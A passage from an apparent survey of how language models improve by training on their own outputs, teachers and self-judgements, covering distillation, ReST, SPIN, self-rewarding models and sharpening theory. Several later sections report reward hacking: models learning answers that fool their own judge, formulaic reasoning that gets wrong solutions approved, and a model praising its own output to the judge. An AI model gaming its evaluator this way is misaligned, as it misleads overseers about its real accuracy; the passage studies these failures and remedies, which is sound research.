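Several teachers together can also produce a student that is better overall than any of them. Suppose one teacher solves 90% of mathematics problems and 50% of programming problems, and another does the reverse, so each averages 70%. A student that copies each teacher only in the field where that teacher is strong averages 90%, although it doesn't beat either teacher there. Song and Zheng caution that good specialists don't automatically produce a student that keeps all their strengths.

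A verifier can improve the student further. The filter in the arithmetic example works just as well on an external teacher's answers. The student then learns only from the teacher's correct answers, so the teacher's average accuracy no longer limits it.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a way past the teacher that needs no verifier during distillation. They start from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and training reduces the reverse KL to the teacher's predictions. With p for the student, q for the teacher and p₀ for a reference model, normally the student before training, they rewrite this objective as maximising

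E[λ log(q(y) / p₀(y))] − KL(p ‖ p₀)

where E is the average over the student's responses y. This is reinforcement learning in which a response earns more reward the more the teacher prefers it to the reference model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. Ordinary distillation is the case λ = 1, and its best solution is the teacher itself. In general, the best solution is

log p(y) = log q(y) + (λ − 1)[log q(y) − log p₀(y)] + constant

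where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If λ is greater than 1, the student goes past the teacher, in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference. The table shows the chance of a right answer on two questions that have only two possible answers, with λ = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Reference | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% | 60% | 90% |
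| Question B | 60% | 40% | 23% |

The student exaggerates the teacher's changes from the reference, so it improves further on question A, where the teacher had improved, and gets even worse on question B, where the teacher had become worse. The method therefore assumes that most of the teacher's changes were improvements, which is plausible if they came from reinforcement learning on correct answers.

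In one experiment, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning to specialize in different fields, then distilled these specialists back into the original model. Of the methods they compared, only the one with λ above 1 produced a single student that consistently beat all the specialists. This was a form of self-teaching, since every teacher was a copy of the student with further training, and the outside information came from the rewards used in that training.

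*RISE* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to one model over time. It first updates the model with a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It then multiplies the change by a factor β greater than 1, in either the weights or the log-probabilities, and uses the extrapolated model as the teacher. This teacher is a guess at what the model would become with further training, so it will be wrong if the last update was wrong.

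### A stronger teacher, a weaker student

The strongest available teacher does not always produce the best student. Busbridge and colleagues showed this by distilling models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next token, so lower is better. As teachers improved, their students improved at first, but beyond some point the students got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

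The KL divergence between student and teacher grew steadily with the teacher's ability, which suggests that better teachers were harder to copy and that the harm from poor copying eventually outweighed the benefit of a better teacher. The teacher's size mattered only through its cross-entropy, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly had the same effect if they predicted text equally well. A student trained for longer can make use of a better teacher, so the gap between student and teacher is not only one of size.

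A self-teacher is the right size for its student. However, the experiments concern pretraining on existing text, and a teacher that sees extra information can still make predictions that the student cannot reproduce.

### When a good teacher is available

Direct comparisons mostly favour the external teacher. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model compares reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's own attempts with fine-tuning the same model on reasoning that R1 had written. Fine-tuning gave clearly better results in mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the present frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, also from 2025, found that training a small model on a larger model's probabilities improved it more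 than reinforcement learning did, with much less computation.

Yang, Liu and colleagues write that on-policy distillation often outperforms reinforcement learning. In *Phantom Gains*, models learned to solve far more new problems from an external teacher's answers than from their own.

A stronger teacher can give more feedback than a verifier. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, a verifier typically returns a single result, while a teacher can provide probabilities to compare with the student's at all 1,000 positions. A stronger teacher can also demonstrate a method that the student would almost never find by sampling.

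The later students started from better models than LLaMA-13B and mostly copied worked reasoning in a few fields where it can be checked. This is closer to the narrow imitation that succeeded in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed, which may explain the apparent conflict with Gudibande and colleagues' findings.

The comparisons leave out the work of training the teacher, R1, which itself learned largely by reinforcement learning. For pretraining, Busbridge and colleagues similarly find that distillation can be more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that depends on its size. For a single student whose teacher does not yet exist, they recommend training the student directly. With enough data or computation, ordinary training does at least as well whether or not a teacher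 already exists.

A developer with a small model, a suitable teacher and permission to use it has little reason to choose self-teaching. The case is much stronger for developers of the most capable models, and for people who can't use the teacher or may lose access to it.

### Where the starting model came from

A developer who trains without an external teacher may still depend on an earlier one, as ProRL did on DeepSeek-R1. Many other self-training experiments start from small Qwen models, including four of the six models in Zhang and colleagues' test on unchecked code. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from larger ones.

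The larger models may have had teachers too. According to AsiaOne, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. People have also posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web, where they can end up in anyone's pretraining data. It is therefore hard to rule out that the Qwen models in a particular experiment learned from GPT-4, though neither fact shows that they did.

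If the starting model was itself distilled from a stronger one, how much that matters depends on the reason for avoiding a teacher. A hospital that downloads a distilled model can still keep its records private, and nobody can cut off its access to weights it already has. But the distillation matters a great deal if the question is where improvement comes from. The best evidence that a distilled starting point isn't necessary comes from the oldest experiments, in which GPT-J and PaLM each improved by training on their own reasoning before there was an assistant like ChatGPT to copy.

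## Rewards, and the model as its own judge

The training loops that improved GPT-J and PaLM compared short final answers, which a translation or an email doesn't have. In 2023 and 2024, researchers instead scored whole responses with rewards and repeated the loop as the model improved. The scores came from reward models trained on human judgements, from automatic checks, and eventually from the model being trained.

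### ReST: a rising threshold

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied the idea to machine translation. ReST alternates two steps:

1. Grow: the model translates each sentence many times. A reward model scores the results, which join the original human translations in one dataset.
2. Improve: a filter keeps the translations whose reward is above a threshold, and the model trains on them. The threshold then rises, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model trains again on what is left.

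Sampling takes the most compute, so several Improve steps reuse the same dataset. The table gives the average reward, out of 100, on a German-to-English test.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

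Adding unfiltered samples raised the reward by only one point, which is consistent with unchecked text producing an average update of zero. Filtering the samples added another 5.9 points. The filter's information came from people, because the reward model was trained on human preferences.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations. However, their scores were highest after one Grow step, while the reward kept rising with the second. Gulcehre and colleagues explain that the reward model becomes less reliable as the student's translations become less like those it learned to score. The student can then raise its reward without translating better. A later method, *ReST-RL* (2025), still uses reward to filter, but it selects promising partial solutions, which the model then completes afresh during online reinforcement learning.

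### ReST-EM: repeated rounds with a correctness check

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a check that returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. They used an answer key for 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and test cases for 2,342 programming tasks from the APPS dataset. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming task. It keeps at most ten correct solutions for each so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. Like STaR, it fine-tunes the original model afresh in each round. It doesn't use STaR's hints, which in early tests produced many solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

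EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a model when some of the relevant information is hidden. Let r(y) be the result of the check, p the model and q any other distribution over responses. Then

log P(right) ≥ E_q[log r(y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over responses drawn from q. The expectation step keeps p fixed and chooses the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. The best q is p(y)r(y), rescaled to add up to one, which is the exact filter from the arithmetic example. With this q, the two sides are equal. The maximisation step keeps q fixed and changes the model to reduce KL(q ‖ p), which amounts to fine-tuning on the correct responses. Neither step can lower the right-hand side, so if both are exact, the chance of a right answer never falls from one round to the next.

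In the arithmetic example, a model that learned the filtered distribution perfectly would always be right after one round, so a second round would change nothing. Real training can benefit from more rounds because it uses a limited number of samples. A model may fail all 32 attempts at a problem in the first round and succeed in the second, which adds a new problem to the training set. PaLM 2-L, the larger of Google's models in the experiment, scored 41.0% on the MATH test after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%.

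The guarantee covers only the training problems, where accuracy rose steadily. On the test problems, the MATH gains were small after the first round, and the second round on APPS made the model worse. Each round produces new solutions to the same problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

PaLM 2-L learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, even when each set had one solution per problem for the same 5,000 or so problems. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions are easier to learn because they resemble what it already writes. But the smaller PaLM 2-S did better when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

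### SPIN: demonstrations as a fixed target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used no explicit reward. Their method, SPIN, needs a set of questions with demonstrations. In each round, the latest model answers the questions, and training teaches the next model to distinguish the demonstrations from these answers. If p_t is the latest model, p the next one, y a demonstration and y′ the latest model's answer, the loss is the average of

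ℓ(λ log(p(y) / p_t(y)) − λ log(p(y′) / p_t(y′))), with ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z))

The function ℓ falls as z rises, so training favours a model that raises the probability of the demonstration relative to that of its predecessor's answer. The positive number λ controls how far the model moves in each round.

Training can't lower the loss any further once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. y and y′ are then interchangeable, so the two terms cancel on average and the average of z is zero, whatever the new model does. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(z) can't be lower than ℓ(0), which is log 2. An unchanged model already achieves this, since both of its ratios are 1. The loss therefore doesn't favour better answers, even if they exist, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations set a ceiling on performance.

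They also show how the model approaches the target if each round finds the exact minimum of the loss:

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) × (p_data(y) / p_t(y))^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations admit that the writer lacks current data, but the model does so only 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 50%, then 67%, then 74%, and approaches 80% without passing it. (Chen and colleagues mostly used a value of 0.1, for which the formula would overshoot the target wildly, so their actual training must have stopped well short of the exact minimum.)

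The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the demonstrations. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2 over four rounds, while another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 57.2. Contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own answers evidently taught it more than further copying did.

The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data. This experiment therefore had an external teacher in effect, even though SPIN doesn't require one.

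### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the model score its own responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. The examples' scores came from a model, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. They count this as the first round. Each of the next two rounds had four steps:

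1. A language model writes new questions, using the procedure from Self-Instruct. In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed Llama 2-Chat 70B, although the model in training can also write them.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each question.
3. The same model scores each response three times, and the scores are averaged. Its prompt offers up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
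4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, unless they tie, and the model trains on these pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

−log σ(d), with d = β[log(p(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)) − log(p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l))]

Here σ(d) is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), p_ref is the model before the round, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It has the same form as SPIN's loss, but SPIN always uses the demonstration as the preferred response. In this method both responses come from the model, so there is no fixed target.

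The table shows the results. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and its win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picks the model's answer over one from GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows how often the model, as a judge, ranked two responses in the same order as people did.

| Round | AlpacaEval win rate | Average answer length, characters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, supervised | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
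| 2, DPO | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3, DPO | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and Yuan and colleagues note that this may have affected the comparison. They also preferred the later models when they judged answers to 50 instructions in a blind test. The models improved little in mathematics and logic, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two DPO rounds. The researchers conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

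The model's judging improved too, mostly because of the scoring examples drawn from human rankings. A model trained without these examples agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding them raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 more. Agreement also depended heavily on the prompt. With a different five-point scale, the model trained without scoring examples agreed with people only 26.6% of the time.

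### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge

If the responses improve faster than the judging, the scores eventually stop being useful. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct in both skills. The model writes seven responses to each question and judges each one 11 times. To train the judging, the method picks the response whose scores vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the written judgements of that response in pairs, in both orders. The best and worst judgements in the resulting ranking become a preference pair for DPO. The responses form pairs as before.

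To stop answers from growing longer, the method prefers the shortest response among those with nearly the highest score, and rejects the longest among those with nearly the lowest. If scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 0.4 of that range, it prefers the shortest response scoring at least 4.2 and rejects the longest scoring at most 3.8.

The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates with a statistical correction for length. The Self-Rewarding model used the same limits on length but had no meta-judge.

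| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so length can't explain these gains. Most of the improvement appeared even without the meta-judge, which added about four points by the end. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with an uncertainty of about two points either way, so it is unclear whether the meta-judge helped there.

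Training the judge also made it more biased. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first. The model was trained to respond in all four rounds, but to judge only in the first two.

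### Preferring one's own text

A judge can also favour text because the judge wrote it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises two early studies. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges favour their own text, longer text and text in particular positions. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model recognises its own text, the more strongly it prefers that text.

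A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The bias remained without a scoring rubric, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding who wrote them offers little protection.

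In a self-rewarding loop, the model writes all the candidates, so adding the same bonus to each would not change their order. The bias matters if the bonus is larger for the responses most typical of the model, because training would then make those responses even more likely, whether or not they are better. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an extreme case in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its response. It proves guarantees for this kind of training, but they don't establish that a model's written judgements are accurate.

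### When good and bad answers become alike

DPO needs a difference between the preferred and rejected responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that this difference shrinks as a self-rewarding model improves. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from Llama 3.1-8B, the gap between preferred and rejected responses had shrunk ninefold by the last round. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning:

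−β(1 − σ(d)) × [∇log p(y_w) − ∇log p(y_l)]

If the two responses are nearly the same to the model, the terms in square brackets nearly cancel, and the weights hardly change. Some narrowing of the gap between responses is natural as the model improves and writes fewer bad ones, but it leaves the model less to learn from in the next round.

Their remedy takes the rejected response from the original model whenever its worst response scores lower than the current model's worst. It also trains a temporary "future" model and uses its best response as the preferred one if that scores higher. Llama 3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate reached 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar computation. Without the future model, the win rate was 29.1%, so the old rejected responses account for nearly all the gain. For Llama 3.1-70B, the full method raised the win rate only from 32.9% to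 33.7%.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own judging with Auto-J, an external judge. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter one did better. But a bigger judge isn't always better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model led to a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% when the 8-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

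### Answers that fool the judge

GPT-4 or GPT-4o judged all the AlpacaEval results, so a student could learn to exploit weaknesses that its own judging shares with theirs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested for this on GSM8K, which has an answer key to check answers against. Qwen3 models trained on their own verdicts and were largely prevented from reasoning before they answered. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled models from other families, and a strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% of them.

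The most effective remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before grading. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, whereas just telling it to recompute the answer left the share unchanged. When the researchers used the new procedure as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers. The procedure suits questions with short answers that the judge can usually solve, but it's hard to see how it would apply to an essay.

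Known answers for a few prompts can also keep the judge reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations became more accurate at first, but much later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

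*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environments in which agents work. The model learned to praise its own output to the judge, so the developers tied part of the reward to a rule-based check, which praise can't influence. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

Evaluation by another model can miss the damage from reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with judges biased towards certain words or towards self-praise. In runs where a model learned to exploit the bias, the biased reward kept climbing while an unbiased one stalled or fell. These models did worse on tests of the skill they were training for, but some lost very little on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model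 as the judge.

Creative writing has no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verdicts inserted stray non-English tokens into stories. This training also raised a measure of repetition from 11.5 to 13.6 for Qwen3-4B, while a method that compared responses in pairs and used a graded curriculum lowered it to 7.5, though a story with little repetition can still be dull.

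## How much a model can gain from its own judgement

When a training loop has no answer key, human ratings or stronger model, φ consists of the model's own verdicts, and everything in the training data comes from the model. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that reworking a model's outputs can't create information the model didn't already contain. Yet PaLM became better at school mathematics by training on its own majority votes. To explain such gains, we need to know how well a model can judge its own answers and why it would recognise a better answer than the one it gave.

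### Revising an answer without help

One can test a model's judgement without training it. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for mistakes, and answers again with the review in its prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, did this with four models and got these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two revisions | CommonsenseQA, first answer | CommonsenseQA, after two revisions |
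|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every score fell, although the smallest drops may be due to chance, since all the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often sound relevant, so asking the models to look for problems may have led them to choose those options.

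Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used an answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing with the same key would have reached 87.9%, because each question has five options, and up to two guesses among the four untried ones would correct half of the wrong answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tested debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. A debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

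These models are old, and newer ones often correct a false start within a single chain of reasoning. Revisions that only sometimes help can also be useful, because a model can be trained on the successful ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had models criticise and rewrite their own solutions to logic puzzles, and kept the cases in which a model rejected its old solution and accepted the new one. Training on these cases improved a model with 12 billion parameters nearly as much as training with an answer key, but did not improve one with 1 billion.

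### A judge that makes mistakes

A model's judgement of its own answers can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model answer the way the accepted answers do, its accuracy rises from 40% to 64% without an external teacher.

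In general, let p be the share of right answers, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

accuracy of accepted answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, there is no gain, even if most of the verdicts are correct. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, 82% of its verdicts are correct. But 90% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before filtering. If b is larger than a, the filter makes the model worse.

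A second round with the same acceptance rates raises accuracy from 64% to 83%, and a third raises it to 93%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, here 8/3, so accuracy would approach 100% with more rounds. This assumes that the judge's errors in one round are independent of its errors in the last. But a judge's mistakes usually have a cause, such as a misconception, that persists from round to round.

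Here is the accuracy, in percent, under three assumptions about the errors. In each case the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in the first round, and the model learns the accepted answers perfectly.

| Rounds | Independent errors | Fixed verdicts | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 83 | 64 | 67 |
| 3 | 93 | 64 | 63 |
| 10 | over 99 | 64 | 26 |

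If the judge's verdict on each answer never changes, only answers it accepts remain after the first round, so later rounds change nothing.

With a blind spot, the judge always misses the mistake in a fifth of the wrong answers. It accepts one in eight of the other wrong answers, so it again accepts 30% of wrong answers overall. Each round, it rejects a fifth of the right answers at random but none of the wrong answers in its blind spot, so those eventually outnumber the right ones. This may be what happens in training runs where the judge's approval keeps rising while accuracy collapses. Taking a majority vote over several judgements reduces random errors but does not correct a blind spot.

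### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this kind of calculation into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f. Multiply the probability of each answer by a weight w that depends on the model's verdict, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If f_w is the resulting distribution, then

generation-verification gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

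In the example, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and the gap is 64% − 40%, or 24 points. The gap is positive if better answers tend to get larger weights on every question. A relative version divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. If the example describes a single question, the room for improvement is 60 points and the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.4.

Fine-tuning then has to reproduce f_w. If the trained model's average score is within ε of f_w's, the model gains at least the gap minus ε. It may gain more for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as learning the answer format a test requires. Song and colleagues therefore measured the gap without training anything. They sampled 128 answers to each GSM8K and MATH question from models that had only been pretrained, and had each model judge each of its own answers once.

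The smallest models, Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, had no gap with almost every method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap depended on how the researchers asked for a judgement. It was positive in all the medium-sized and large models when the model wrote out its reasons before giving a score. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct", some models with up to 32 billion parameters had no gap.

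With written scores, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, probably because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a filter to remove.

Some models also judged the answers of others. The gap grew when the judge was stronger and shrank when the writer was stronger. This suggests why repeated self-training stops helping. Each round improves the writer, and the gap falls to about zero within a handful of rounds. Larger models reached that point about as quickly as smaller ones, and the answers became less diverse over the rounds.

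Most models also had no gap on factual questions, or on reasoning and planning tasks that were beyond their abilities. For factual questions, this is probably because checking an answer, such as who wrote a book, requires already knowing it, whereas someone can check a solution to an equation without being able to solve it.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A model can learn a fact well enough to recognise it but not well enough to recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. All eight could confirm the facts before they could state them, though this difference usually disappeared with more training. After the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to state the invented ones but could still recognise many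 of them.

Next, the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. The models then gave the new answers but judged both the old and new answers correct. Nothing in the training data had marked the old answers as false. In this state, a model's judgement doesn't help determine which answer is current.

The same pattern appears in much larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it filtered its own answers at those rates, 87% of the answers it kept would be right.

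However, Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. GPT 5.4 would probably accept its own wrong scores more often than the ones they supplied, because it already finds the scores it produces likely. That could explain why Song and colleagues, who had models judge their own answers, mostly found no gap on factual questions. Self-training is therefore unlikely to produce the full rise from 50% to 87%.

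### Sharpening

If a model can recognise facts that it can't recall, then training on its own judgement can improve its answers without adding information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, base a general theory on this idea. They describe self-improvement as sharpening, which moves probability towards the responses that the model itself rates highest. The rating is called a self-reward. It could be a written score, but most of their theory uses the simplest choice, the logarithm of the probability that the original model p₀ gives to the whole response:

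r(y) = log p₀(y)

A model can need training to give its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time, and the most probable first token can lead to a less probable response. Suppose a response begins with "A" with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of two equally likely ways, so each of these responses has probability 0.3. With probability 0.4 it begins with "B", which has only one continuation, so that complete response has probability 0.4. Always picking the most probable next token produces a response beginning with "A", even though the one beginning with "B" is more probable.

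Judging a response is easier than writing one, at least when the measure is probability. A model can easily calculate the probability of a response that has already been written. Finding the most probable response is harder, because there are far too many possible thousand-token responses to try them all, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in every case.

Huang, Block and colleagues study two ways to sharpen a model. One samples several responses to each question and fine-tunes on the most probable. The other uses reinforcement learning with r as the reward and a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best solution is then

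p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) = p₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results. In the arithmetic example near the start, the right chains A and B had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the wrong chains C and D had 0.5 and 0.2. This raises C to 0.74 and cuts the chance of a right answer from 30% to 15%. If C had been the right chain, the same training would have raised the chance of a right answer from 50% to 74%.

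Sharpening therefore helps only if the responses a model rates highly tend to be right. In tests with seven models and six tasks, they often were. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often gave better results than choosing the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on such responses also improved several of the models.

The proofs show how many sampled responses and probability calculations a method needs to produce a sharpened model. Fine-tuning succeeds if the original model has enough coverage, meaning that it gives enough probability to the best responses. It takes about 460 samples to have a 99% chance of drawing a response whose probability is 1%, and proportionally more for a rarer one.

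In the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per question can do substantially better than fine-tuning, but a method that adjusts the number as it goes can. Reinforcement learning can avoid the need for coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses. None of these theorems shows that the most probable response is correct, and Huang, Block and colleagues say that they assume it is useful.

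### How quickly the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model what happens over the course of training. Let S be the model's uncertainty about an ordinary response, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. Let V be its uncertainty about the best of several responses, which it chooses by discarding those it scores poorly and taking the most probable of the rest, with an adjustment for length. V starts lower than S. In a simplified form of their model, both fall in proportion to the gap between them:

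dS/dt = −α(S − V) and dV/dt = −β(S − V), with α > β

The gap then shrinks exponentially, in proportion to exp(−(α − β)t), and both quantities approach the limit

(αV₀ − βS₀) / (α − β)

where S₀ and V₀ are their starting values. If S starts at 10, V starts at 6, and S falls three times as fast as V, both end at 4. If the model's selected responses never improved (β = 0), S would stop at 6. A model can therefore go beyond the level of its first selected responses, but only if those also get better during training. (The full model also allows the gap to stop shrinking before it reaches zero.)

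The training curves of several models followed this exponential pattern. But Sun, Liang and colleagues chose the equations to describe such curves rather than deriving them from how networks learn. Their measure of ability also measures confidence, and in the blind-spot example, a model could become more confident while its accuracy fell.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If self-training only sharpens a model, it should improve the first attempt and do little for the best of many attempts. Suppose a model solves question A half the time and question B one time in twenty. After sharpening, it might always solve A and never solve B. Its average pass@1 would rise from 27.5% to 50%, while its pass@32 would fall from about 90% to 50%.

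In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt, but the starting models caught up or overtook them with many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions easier to find.

One reply, ProRL, trained for much longer and reported solutions to problems that the starting model never solved. Wu and colleagues compared a later ProRL model with its starting model and also found such gains, but they found more losses. Another reply was that allowing many attempts rewards luck. A model that guesses the right answer 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of guessing it at least once in 100 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained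 models kept their lead.

The results so far come from training with an outside verifier. A model that relies on its own judgement has less information to learn from, so we would expect it to gain fewer new abilities. Qi and colleagues tested this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is which from what each person says. The researchers used DPO to train Gemma 3 models on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, and the models judged each solution several times. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

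| Parameters | Before training | Own verdicts | Own revisions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The column for own verdicts shows the best of four settings for how strict the judge was, so it slightly overstates the method's benefit. With the other three settings, the smallest model got worse. The largest model's revisions scored within a point of those made with the answer key, although the key added only six points at that size.

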